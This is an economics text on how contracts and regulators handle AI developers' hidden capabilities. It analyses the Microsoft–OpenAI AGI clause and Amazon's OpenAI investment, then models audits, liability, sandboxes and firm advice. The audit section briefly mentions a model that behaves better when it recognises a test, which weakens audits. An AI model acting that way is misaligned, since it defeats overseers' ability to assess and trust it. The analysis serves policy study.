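When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

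OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Suppose that taking back Microsoft's rights was worth $20 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI would gain that amount by declaring AGI even if it had not built it, so Microsoft could learn nothing from the declaration. A claim is informative only if making it falsely is worse for the claimant than making it truthfully. A false declaration might have led to a lawsuit or lost OpenAI the goodwill of Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing power. But a true one might have done the same, because Microsoft would have had $20 billion at stake either way.

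OpenAI could also gain from this power without using it, because Microsoft would presumably have given up something in a renegotiation to remove the risk of a declaration.

The clause gave OpenAI an incentive to overstate its capability, whereas abler developers are usually tempted to understate theirs, as in the claims example. Microsoft would lose its rights just when its investment had been most successful, which gave it a reason to develop its own models. Still, the theory offers some justification for releasing a very successful lab from its obligations. A lab with AGI would have excellent offers elsewhere, so a partner that wanted to keep it would have to improve its terms anyway.

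### A test based on profit

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, in which case OpenAI had to meet both.

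Accountants can check profits much more easily than experts can check whether a machine outperforms people at most work. A profit test also makes a false claim harder to make, since a weak lab can't easily earn $100 billion. But the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI could claim that ability based on a forecast, and the two sides would then argue about its sales projections instead of its technology.

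Profit is also a poor measure of capability, because it depends on price competition and the number of users as well as on the quality of the model. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so AGI as the contract defined it was a long way off. This protected Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay the early investors everything they were due.

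### Asking a panel of experts

In October 2025, Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, signed a new agreement with the company. Under it, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had nothing to gain under this contract by hiding AGI, so only a claim that would earn it better terms needed checking, as with Baron and Besanko's audits.

The announcement did not explain how the companies would choose the experts, what evidence the experts would see, or what a rejected claim would cost OpenAI. The cost of rejection matters because it could deter premature claims. If a successful declaration were worth $10 billion to OpenAI and the panel wrongly approved one premature claim in ten, a premature claim would be worth $1 billion on average before any penalty. To deter it, a rejection would have to cost OpenAI more than about $1.1 billion, and embarrassment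 alone might not do that much damage.

The panel would also have had to give a yes-or-no verdict on a gradual improvement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called declaring an AGI milestone for oneself "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder, and in March 2025 OpenAI itself described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Even the best measurements of AI are open to dispute, as the gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's own records shows. A small measurement error changes a developer's pay only slightly under the price lists that contract theory recommends, but it can decide the whole outcome under a single threshold.

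The October agreement reduced what depended on that decision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end the exclusivity of that licence, OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from a false declaration, and a less accurate panel could deter one.

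The agreement also used computing power as a proxy for capability. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. Here OpenAI needed the protection, because Microsoft would know more about the models it was building. Computing use leaves records that an auditor can inspect, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as researchers learn to train better models with the same amount of computing power.

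Another term allowed OpenAI to release models whose weights anyone can download, provided they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria.

### The same terms whatever OpenAI builds

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) says that under the new terms its revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI had not declared AGI, so the panel never had to rule.

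| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No term announced |
| Clouds that can offer OpenAI's models to software developers | Only Microsoft's until AGI | Any |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

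This is pooling, since OpenAI gets the same contract however capable it becomes. In the claims example, the best menu is worth only 2 more to the agency than a single contract, so the agency would drop the menu if running it cost more than that. A clause that leads to years of argument about the meaning of AGI could easily cost more than it is worth.

The payments still depend on how well OpenAI does commercially. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's sales, and GeekWire cites a report in The Information that the cap is $38 billion. If both figures are right and the share applies to all sales, OpenAI will reach the cap at $190 billion in sales. It will pay the full 20% if its sales total $100 billion by the end of 2030, but only 10% overall if they total $380 billion, because it keeps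 all sales revenue beyond $190 billion. In the theory of cost-sharing contracts, the ablest developer likewise keeps all of any extra gain it makes, although there is no sign that the companies chose the cap for this reason.

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI also let it benefit from OpenAI's abilities without anyone having to measure them. The shares were worth about $135 billion in October 2025, more than three times the reported cap on the revenue share. If OpenAI builds something extraordinary, the shares will presumably rise in value, and the same achievement would no longer end Microsoft's licence.

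Neither company has said that it wanted to limit informational rent. They said they wanted flexibility and more predictability, but competition between cloud providers probably explains the April amendment better. OpenAI wanted to sell its models through Microsoft's rivals. In February the companies had confirmed that basic requests to OpenAI's models had to run on Microsoft's cloud, even when they came from a partnership with Amazon. The amendment removed this restriction, and Amazon's chief executive announced the same day that its cloud customers would get OpenAI's models within weeks. A month before the amendment, OpenAI had told investors that its dependence on Microsoft was a business risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. Microsoft had begun to release its own models. It gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its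 own AI revenue, while OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI on the same day as the February statement. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it would pay $15 billion at the end of March. It could pay the other $35 billion whenever it chose, but had to do so if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares on a US stock market. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

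Both parts of the investment were priced at about $688 a share. If OpenAI prospered, Amazon would want to buy more at that price without being required to, so the triggers mattered mainly if Amazon came to think the shares were worth less. In that case OpenAI would need the money most and would have the strongest incentive to claim that it had met a milestone.

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that sets out the terms, calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event" but blacks out the definition, so the public does not know what it was. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. It is unclear whether Amazon could dispute the notice, because part of the relevant sentence is also blacked out. The letter caps what either side can recover from the other, except in cases of intentional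 fraud or wilful misconduct. A deliberately false notice could therefore cost OpenAI more than an honest mistake, and this kind of difference makes a claim informative.

Two days before the companies signed, while they were still negotiating terms, The Information reported that the extra money might depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or listing its shares, according to Sharma's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Altman then told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, whereas an AGI milestone in this contract would have released money.

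### Why a listing is easier to verify

Before a company can list its shares in the United States, it has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the SEC. The final version contains audited accounts and is public, so Amazon, OpenAI and a judge would all agree on whether and when it appeared. No comparable document shows that a company has achieved AGI.

Under Amazon's letter, payment would be due four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing or five business days after the public filing, whichever came later. In June, OpenAI announced that it had filed a confidential S-1 but that a listing "may be a while", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Because the filing was confidential, it did not oblige Amazon to pay.

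But a listing is weak evidence of ability. Suppose strong and weak labs are equally common, and 80% of strong ones and 60% of weak ones would list before the end of 2028. Learning that a lab had listed would raise the chance it was strong only from 50% to about 57%. A lab also chooses when to list, and may list because investors are enthusiastic about AI in general. Amazon would learn much more from the accounts and the share price, but it would already have to buy at the price agreed in February.

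Unlike a capability milestone, a listing also gives an investor a market where it can sell its shares. Amazon might therefore have wanted the listing trigger even if it could have measured OpenAI's abilities perfectly.

### An early payment

Amazon invested the remaining money without waiting for a listing, putting in $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). It did not give a reason. According to LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek account based on Financial Times reporting, neither condition for the second part had been met. The split payment fits that account, because meeting either condition would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, while a voluntary purchase could be of any size. The split isn't conclusive, though, because the letter allowed a partial purchase if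 the law prevented a full one.

Amazon's cloud business is a more likely reason for its early payment than protection from OpenAI's private information. By waiting, Amazon could have watched OpenAI for up to two more years and still bought at February's price, although a listing or the undisclosed milestone might have forced it to pay sooner. OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud division by $100 billion over eight years and to use Amazon's own AI chips on a very large scale, so money invested in OpenAI could return as sales. The two deals were also linked, since Amazon's commitment to invest would end if the companies' collaboration agreement ended.

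The decision has paid off so far, at least on paper. The March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and in early November it reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, so if Amazon had insisted on a listing before paying, OpenAI would still be waiting for the money.

### What the deals can reveal about screening

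The AGI clause was probably never meant to sort able developers from less able ones. In the basic theory, the principal designs the contract and the developer already knows its type. But OpenAI was the side that insisted on the clause, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and in 2019 it could hardly have known whether it would ever build AGI. The clause served OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which an exclusive licence for one company might have obstructed.

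Microsoft dealt with its ignorance more simply, by investing in stages. It put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and could see what OpenAI had achieved before each payment. Staged investment requires no definition of AGI, but it leaves the developer unsure of its next round of funding, and the investor may have to pay a much higher price once the developer has succeeded.

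Neither company offered OpenAI a menu from which its choice would have revealed its ability, so the two deals can't show that screening fails. Both involve the same developer, and some of the most relevant terms are still secret. It would take many contracts with labs of different abilities to find out whether investors who offer menus do better than those who don't.

Investors have kept using milestones since the AGI clause ended or was about to end. Google's and Amazon's April commitments to Anthropic both include milestones, and Amazon's milestones are commercial. Commercial results are easier to verify than AGI and give an investor more information than a listing does. By the end of July, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion out of a possible $33 billion, according to LiFO. If those figures cover all of Amazon's investments in the company, about $5 billion of the $20 billion tied to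 milestones had already been paid. Anthropic may have met its targets, or Amazon may have paid early, as it did with OpenAI.

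## Regulating a developer whose risks are private information

Amazon and Microsoft could offer OpenAI money that depended on what it achieved. A regulator that decides whether a model may be sold can usually offer only permission, so it has to rely on limits, tests and fines. A buyer wants to learn the developer's private costs, whereas a regulator wants to learn how much harm a model might do to outsiders and how much safety work it can require before the developer abandons the product.

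### Regulation without payments

Suppose a developer earns 10q − q²/2 from deploying its model at scale q. Each unit of deployment causes outsiders a harm of 2 if the model is fairly safe and 4 if it is riskier. The two cases are equally likely, and only the developer knows which is true. The efficient scale is 8 for the safer model and 6 for the riskier one, the same as the amounts in the claims example. But the developer bears none of the harm, so it wants a scale of 10 either way.

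The benefits agency could sort developers with a menu of contracts because extra work was easier for the abler ones. Here the safer and riskier developers want the same thing. Any offer that attracts one attracts the other, so no menu can separate them, even if the regulator can pay. The regulator does best to cap both at seven units of deployment, where the last unit is worth 3, the same as the average harm per unit. The cap loses only 0.5 of surplus, whichever model the developer has. If the riskier model instead did harm of 20 per unit, the average harm would be 11, more than even the first unit is worth, and the regulator would ban both models. If the developer's model was in fact the safer one, the ban would lose a surplus of 32.

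The cost of safety raises a different problem, because the developer pays it. Suppose the regulator requires an amount of safety work s, which is worth 10s − s²/2 to the public if the developer releases its model and nothing if it doesn't. Release earns the developer 20, and each unit of safety work costs an abler developer 2 and a less able one 4. If the regulator offers a choice of standards, both types choose the lower one. The highest standard that both will accept is five, because five units cost the less able developer all of the 20 it earns from release. That standard is worth 37.5 to the public. A standard of ten is worth 50, but only the abler developer would meet it, so the regulator sets five unless more than three-quarters of developers are abler.

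At a standard of five, the more able developer keeps 10 that it would have spent on safety if the regulator had known its costs. This is an informational rent, and the public gets less safety work because of it. The regulator might recover some of this rent by allowing developers that meet a stricter standard to deploy more widely, using the right to sell in place of a payment.

Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's regulation problem without subsidies. The regulator decides which outputs to permit, and the firm picks one. An unregulated monopolist sells too little at too high a price. Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which a price cap is better than any other set of permitted outputs. Firms that prefer a price below the cap charge that price, and the rest charge the cap.

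In the claims example, suppose the public buys q units at a price of 10 − q and unit costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4. An unregulated monopolist would charge between 6 and 7, depending on its cost. With a price cap of 4, every firm charges 4 and sells six units. Total surplus averages 24, compared with 18.5 without regulation and 24.7 if the regulator knew the costs. Consumers get 18, the same as the agency got from its best single contract. The full price list, which requires payments, was worth 18.7 to the agency, so here the regulator loses little by being unable to pay.

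A regulator setting a cap has to consider whether firms will stay open. Amador and Bagwell show that a regulator that ignored this would set the cap too low for the highest-cost firms, which would then close. The regulator can raise the cap until the highest-cost firm breaks even, or accept that some firms will close. If firms also have a fixed cost, letting the highest-cost ones close can be the better choice.

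A developer that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will usually deploy too much. A ceiling on deployment can correct this, just as a price cap can correct a firm that sells too little.

### A choice between an audit and liability

To tell a safe developer from a risky one, a regulator needs a rule that burdens the risky one more. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 newspaper article, the Harvard economist Fryer proposes letting developers choose between two such rules. Fryer objects that current laws create uncertainty and paperwork without showing regulators who is dangerous. Illinois, for example, prohibits AI that has discriminatory effects in hiring. Fryer reports that legal risk has led companies to drop hiring algorithms that selected on merit better than people did. Fryer works with those companies, which have their own reasons to dislike the law.

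A regulator could let each developer choose between two tracks. On the first, the developer opens its systems to a certified auditor and gets lighter rules in return. On the second, it discloses nothing but pays for any harm its systems do, whether or not it was careless (strict liability). A safe developer has little to fear from an audit, while a risky one should prefer the second track. Each developer's choice would then reveal its risk, just as a vendor's choice from the agency's menu revealed its costs.

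Whether the tracks separate developers depends on how well the audit tells safe ones from risky ones. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, a safe developer expects to pay 10 in damages under strict liability and a risky one 40. The audit track costs 2 in compliance, plus a fine F for failing. A safe developer fails 5% of the time and a risky one 50%. The safe developer chooses the audit if 2 + 0.05F is no more than 10, which requires a fine of at most 160. The risky developer avoids the audit if 2 + 0.5F is at least 40, which requires a fine of at least 76. Any fine from 76 to 160 separates them.

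Suppose a cruder audit fails 20% of safe developers and 40% of risky ones. The safe developer will accept a fine of up to 40, but only a fine of at least 95 will keep the risky one away, so no fine does both. With these damages and compliance costs, a risky developer must be at least 4.75 times as likely to fail as a safe one for any fine to work. Few AI audits can reliably achieve that today, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test narrows the gap further. Licensing has a similar problem when regulators see only a model's outputs. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* showed that a provider can sometimes pass by mixing models that would each fail.

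The proposal also requires developers to be able to pay the damages they owe. Suppose the expected damages of 10 and 40 come from a 1% and a 4% chance of a $1 billion accident, and that neither developer has more than $250 million. Their expected damages fall to 2.5 and 10. Even with the better audit, the safe developer now accepts a fine of at most 10, while a fine of at least 16 is needed to deter the risky one from choosing the audit. With a fine between 10 and 16, the risky developer would choose the audit and the safe one would choose liability, the reverse of the intended result.

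If developers could always pay, and damages always matched the harm, it is not obvious why a regulator would want the audit track, since strict liability for everyone would already give each developer a reason to weigh the harm it might do. With a fine of 76, the audit track lowers the safe developer's average payment from 10 to 5.8, but it also removes that developer's reason to limit harm after the audit, because it no longer pays damages. The track is more useful if lawsuits are slow, victims can't trace the harm to a particular model, or the regulator needs the auditor's information for other purposes.

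A more basic objection is that developers may not know how risky they are. With the better audit and a fine of 100, a developer chooses the audit if it thinks there is less than a one-in-five chance that it is risky. A risky developer that believes its model is safe will therefore choose the audit, and half the time it will pass and get the lighter rules. The menu sorts developers by how confident they are, and even a start-up that has barely tested its product may be very confident.

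### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the regulator cannot observe how confident a developer is that its algorithm is safe. The algorithm could do harm in proportion to the number of people using it, but nobody knows how much. The developer can release it to some or all users, which may show how harmful it is. In a second period, the developer expands the release or withdraws the algorithm. The most optimistic developers think it will do no harm, and the most pessimistic share the regulator's estimate.

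Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. A tax on the harm that occurs works well if everyone agrees on the risks, because the developer then expects to pay what society expects to lose. An optimistic developer expects to pay less, so it releases its AI too widely. It may later have to pay in full, but by then the harm has happened.

The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects. This deals with the harm done during a test but not with the developer's reasons for running one. Suppose there are a million potential users. A test on 10,000 of them would settle whether the algorithm is safe enough, and the probability that a smaller test does so is the square root of the ratio of its size to 10,000. The regulator thinks each test user costs society $250 and a conclusive test would be worth $2 for each potential user. The best test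 then has 1,600 users and a 40% chance of settling the question.

Suppose an optimistic developer, expecting good news, values a conclusive test at $3 for each potential user. If a tax makes it bear the full $250 for every test user, it will test on 3,600 users. Raising the charge to $375 reduces the test to 1,600 users, but at that charge a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs would test on only about 700. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes, and if the regulator asks about those beliefs, the developer gains by pretending to be pessimistic.

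Guerreiro and colleagues show that a rule on quantities avoids the problem. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the test to 1,600 users in this example, then either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Every developer wants to test on at least 1,600 users, so they all test on exactly 1,600. After the test, every developer wants to sell whenever the regulator would approve. The regulator reaches the social optimum without learning what any developer believes.

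In the claims example, hidden information forced the agency to give up useful work. The regulator avoids a similar loss here because of several assumptions. The most important is that every developer is at least as optimistic as society. A more pessimistic developer, perhaps one that had seen something alarming, might test on fewer people than the limit allows, and the regulator would learn less than it wanted. The model also assumes that test results are public, so a developer cannot hide a bad one, and that testing has no fixed cost that might lead a developer to skip it.

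The regulator must also be able to reverse a release. Otherwise the limited test loses its purpose, and the best rule is either to allow an algorithm or to forbid it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

The social optimum in this model is the best outcome by the regulator's estimate of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the difference in beliefs between the regulator and developers as honest disagreement, and they note that their test does not screen developers as a menu does. If developers are optimistic because they know more, a rule that does not use their beliefs loses useful information. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realised harm do better when developers are much better informed and the two sides mostly agree.

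In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Joshua Gans finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many cases, but the developers in his model do not have the private beliefs that cause the problem here. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that only simple taxes, charged at a fixed rate per user, fail under private beliefs. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number of users would work, but it would in effect be a quantity limit.

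They associate their rule with Europe and liability with the United States. Europe's AI Act bans some uses and provides for "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies test systems under supervision. But the American government also controls quantities when it is worried enough, as it did in June 2026, when an export control order took Fable 5 off the market.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

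In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that the firm learns at least as much as the regulator about whether its technology is dangerous. The regulator knows that the firm is less cautious than society, but not what the firm has learned or how much risk the firm will accept. The regulator looks for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

Suppose that society gains 10 from the release of a model if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while the developer gains 10 or loses 20. The regulator wants a release only if the chance of danger is below one in eleven, but the developer will accept any chance below one in three. Both initially put the chance at 40%, so neither would want a release.

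The developer then runs private tests that would catch a dangerous model half the time. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to 25% and the developer releases it. Society loses 14 on average, but would have lost nothing without the tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, in which the developer learns enough to continue but not enough to justify continuing. It arises naturally when disasters are rare, because each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident.

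A regulator that forbids the release avoids the loss, but it also blocks a developer whose tests would catch 95% of dangerous models, even though a model that passed those tests would have only about a 3% chance of being dangerous. The regulator cannot tell whether a developer's confidence is well founded. Forbidding release guarantees a payoff of zero. No rule can guarantee more, because the developer may have learned nothing, in which case the regulator can do no better than make the decision itself.

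A tax could also stop the release if the regulator knew the developer's attitude to harm. A tax of about 7.3 on release would make this developer as cautious as the regulator. But a developer that expected to lose nothing from a disaster would still release at a 25% chance of danger, because its expected earnings of 7.5 would exceed the tax. In a more realistic calculation, Koh and Sanguanmoo set the regulator's risk aversion at 2 on a standard measure. Under a tax that rises in proportion to the technology's scale, the worst-case loss stays bounded if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without limit as the technology expands if it is 1.4.

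In the full model, the technology expands in irreversible steps. The best rule is an "adaptive sandbox", which lets the firm expand up to a limit without charging or rewarding it for each extra step. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it ran the project on its own evidence, so the limit rises with good news and falls with bad. Similarly, in drug trials, companies give a new drug to larger groups of people as the evidence improves.

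Below the limit, the firm faces no charge or reward, so it is free to act on what it learns. Because the firm is less cautious than society, whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would also want it to. A subsidy would lead the firm to carry on after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review which found that some financial regulators had become "cheerleaders" for the companies in their sandboxes.

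Unlike the agency's menu, a sandbox works even if the regulator cannot commit to leaving the terms alone. If the firm stops early, the regulator has no reason to push it to continue. If the firm reaches the limit and asks for more, the regulator cannot rule out that the firm is only weakly optimistic, so it has no clear reason to raise the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of steps is finite, only the sandbox among the rules with the best guarantee survives without commitment. A regulator whose successor may take a different view could find a sandbox more useful than a slightly better rule it cannot keep.

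They also criticise liability. A rule that depends on the eventual harm works only if the technology spreads far enough to show its effects, and by then a limit would come too late.

A regulator also has to decide who gets access first. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both look for flaws in the bank's software. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can repair some flaws before the attacker starts, and liability for breaches makes it work harder to do so. But the attacker expects these repairs and searches faster, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. It can therefore be best to make the bank liable for only part of the harm, unless its head start is long. This analysis helps explain why Anthropic gave a small group of firms early access to Mythos, but a regulator cannot use it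 to determine how dangerous Mythos is.

### Asking the firms

A regulator that can't test a product may have to ask the companies developing it how good it is. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a case in which firms know exactly how good a new technology will be. The regulator hears their recommendations, then either approves or prohibits the technology. It cannot pay the firms, punish a misleading recommendation or commit in advance to how it will decide. One established firm dominates the current market, and if the regulator approves the technology, whichever firm makes the best new product will take over the whole market.

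If the established firm has no rivals, it recommends the new technology only when it would earn more than it does now. In this model, that is also when the product is better for society, so the regulator can get the best possible result by following the firm's advice. This works only if harmful products are less profitable than the ones they replace. An AI product could easily be both harmful and very profitable, which would make the firm's advice much less useful.

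Firms' advice to the regulator is less informative when they have rivals. The established firm opposes a good technology whenever a rival would win the new market, and a rival supports any technology that would let it win, however harmful. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the current one. With one firm, the regulator approves whenever the new product is better, which is half the time. With two firms, the better of the two new products beats the current one 75% of the time, but the regulator approves only 37.5% of the time. With five, the figures are about 97% and 19%.

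If there are enough rivals, the regulator expects the winning product to be good and approves by default whenever any firm asks, so some harmful products get through. A regulator that cares almost entirely about avoiding harm never approves by default, and its approvals become rarer as more firms compete. A second bidder helped the benefits agency, but a regulator that relies on what firms tell it may learn less from several firms than from one.

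Callander and Li exclude technologies that firms can test on a small scale or support with hard evidence, so the model fits decisions that regulators have to make before anyone can run a useful test. They also assume that a firm with nothing to gain stays silent. With three or more firms, all of them could also tell the truth while the regulator ignores any single firm that disagrees, but they would need to coordinate without profiting from it. The paper suggests remedies such as delaying rivals' entry into the new market, which gives the established firm a reason to speak up for a good technology.

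### What the models do to deployment

The benefits agency cut the smaller contract to save rent on the larger one. Most of the regulators described here pay no rent, so they don't have that reason to limit deployment. They lose useful deployment mainly because they have to treat safe and dangerous developers alike. The table shows where this happens and includes Baron and Myerson's regulator for comparison.

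| Model | What the developer hides | What the regulator can use | Does deployment end below the efficient level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson | Its unit cost | Prices and subsidies | Yes, except for the lowest-cost firm |
| Amador and Bagwell | Its unit cost | Limits on price or output | Usually, and some high-cost firms may close |
| Fryer | How risky it is | Audits, fines and liability | Not necessarily; it may be too high on the audit track |
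| Guerreiro and colleagues | How dangerous it thinks its product is | Limited tests, then approval or withdrawal | No, by the regulator's own estimate of the harm |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | What it has learned and how much risk it accepts | A limit that moves with the evidence | Yes, if the developer has good reason to be confident; otherwise it can be too high |
| Callander and Li | How good or harmful the product is | Approval or prohibition, on firms' advice | Yes with a few rivals; with many, harmful products get through |

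How much useful deployment a moving limit prevents depends on what the regulator can see for itself. In the example with tests that catch 95% of dangerous models, forbidding release makes society worse off by 4 on average, and a regulator that saw the results could avoid this loss by allowing release when the model passed. A regulator that receives only summaries of risk, as in California and New York, could not easily tell a thorough test from a weak one, so it would have little reason to raise the limit.
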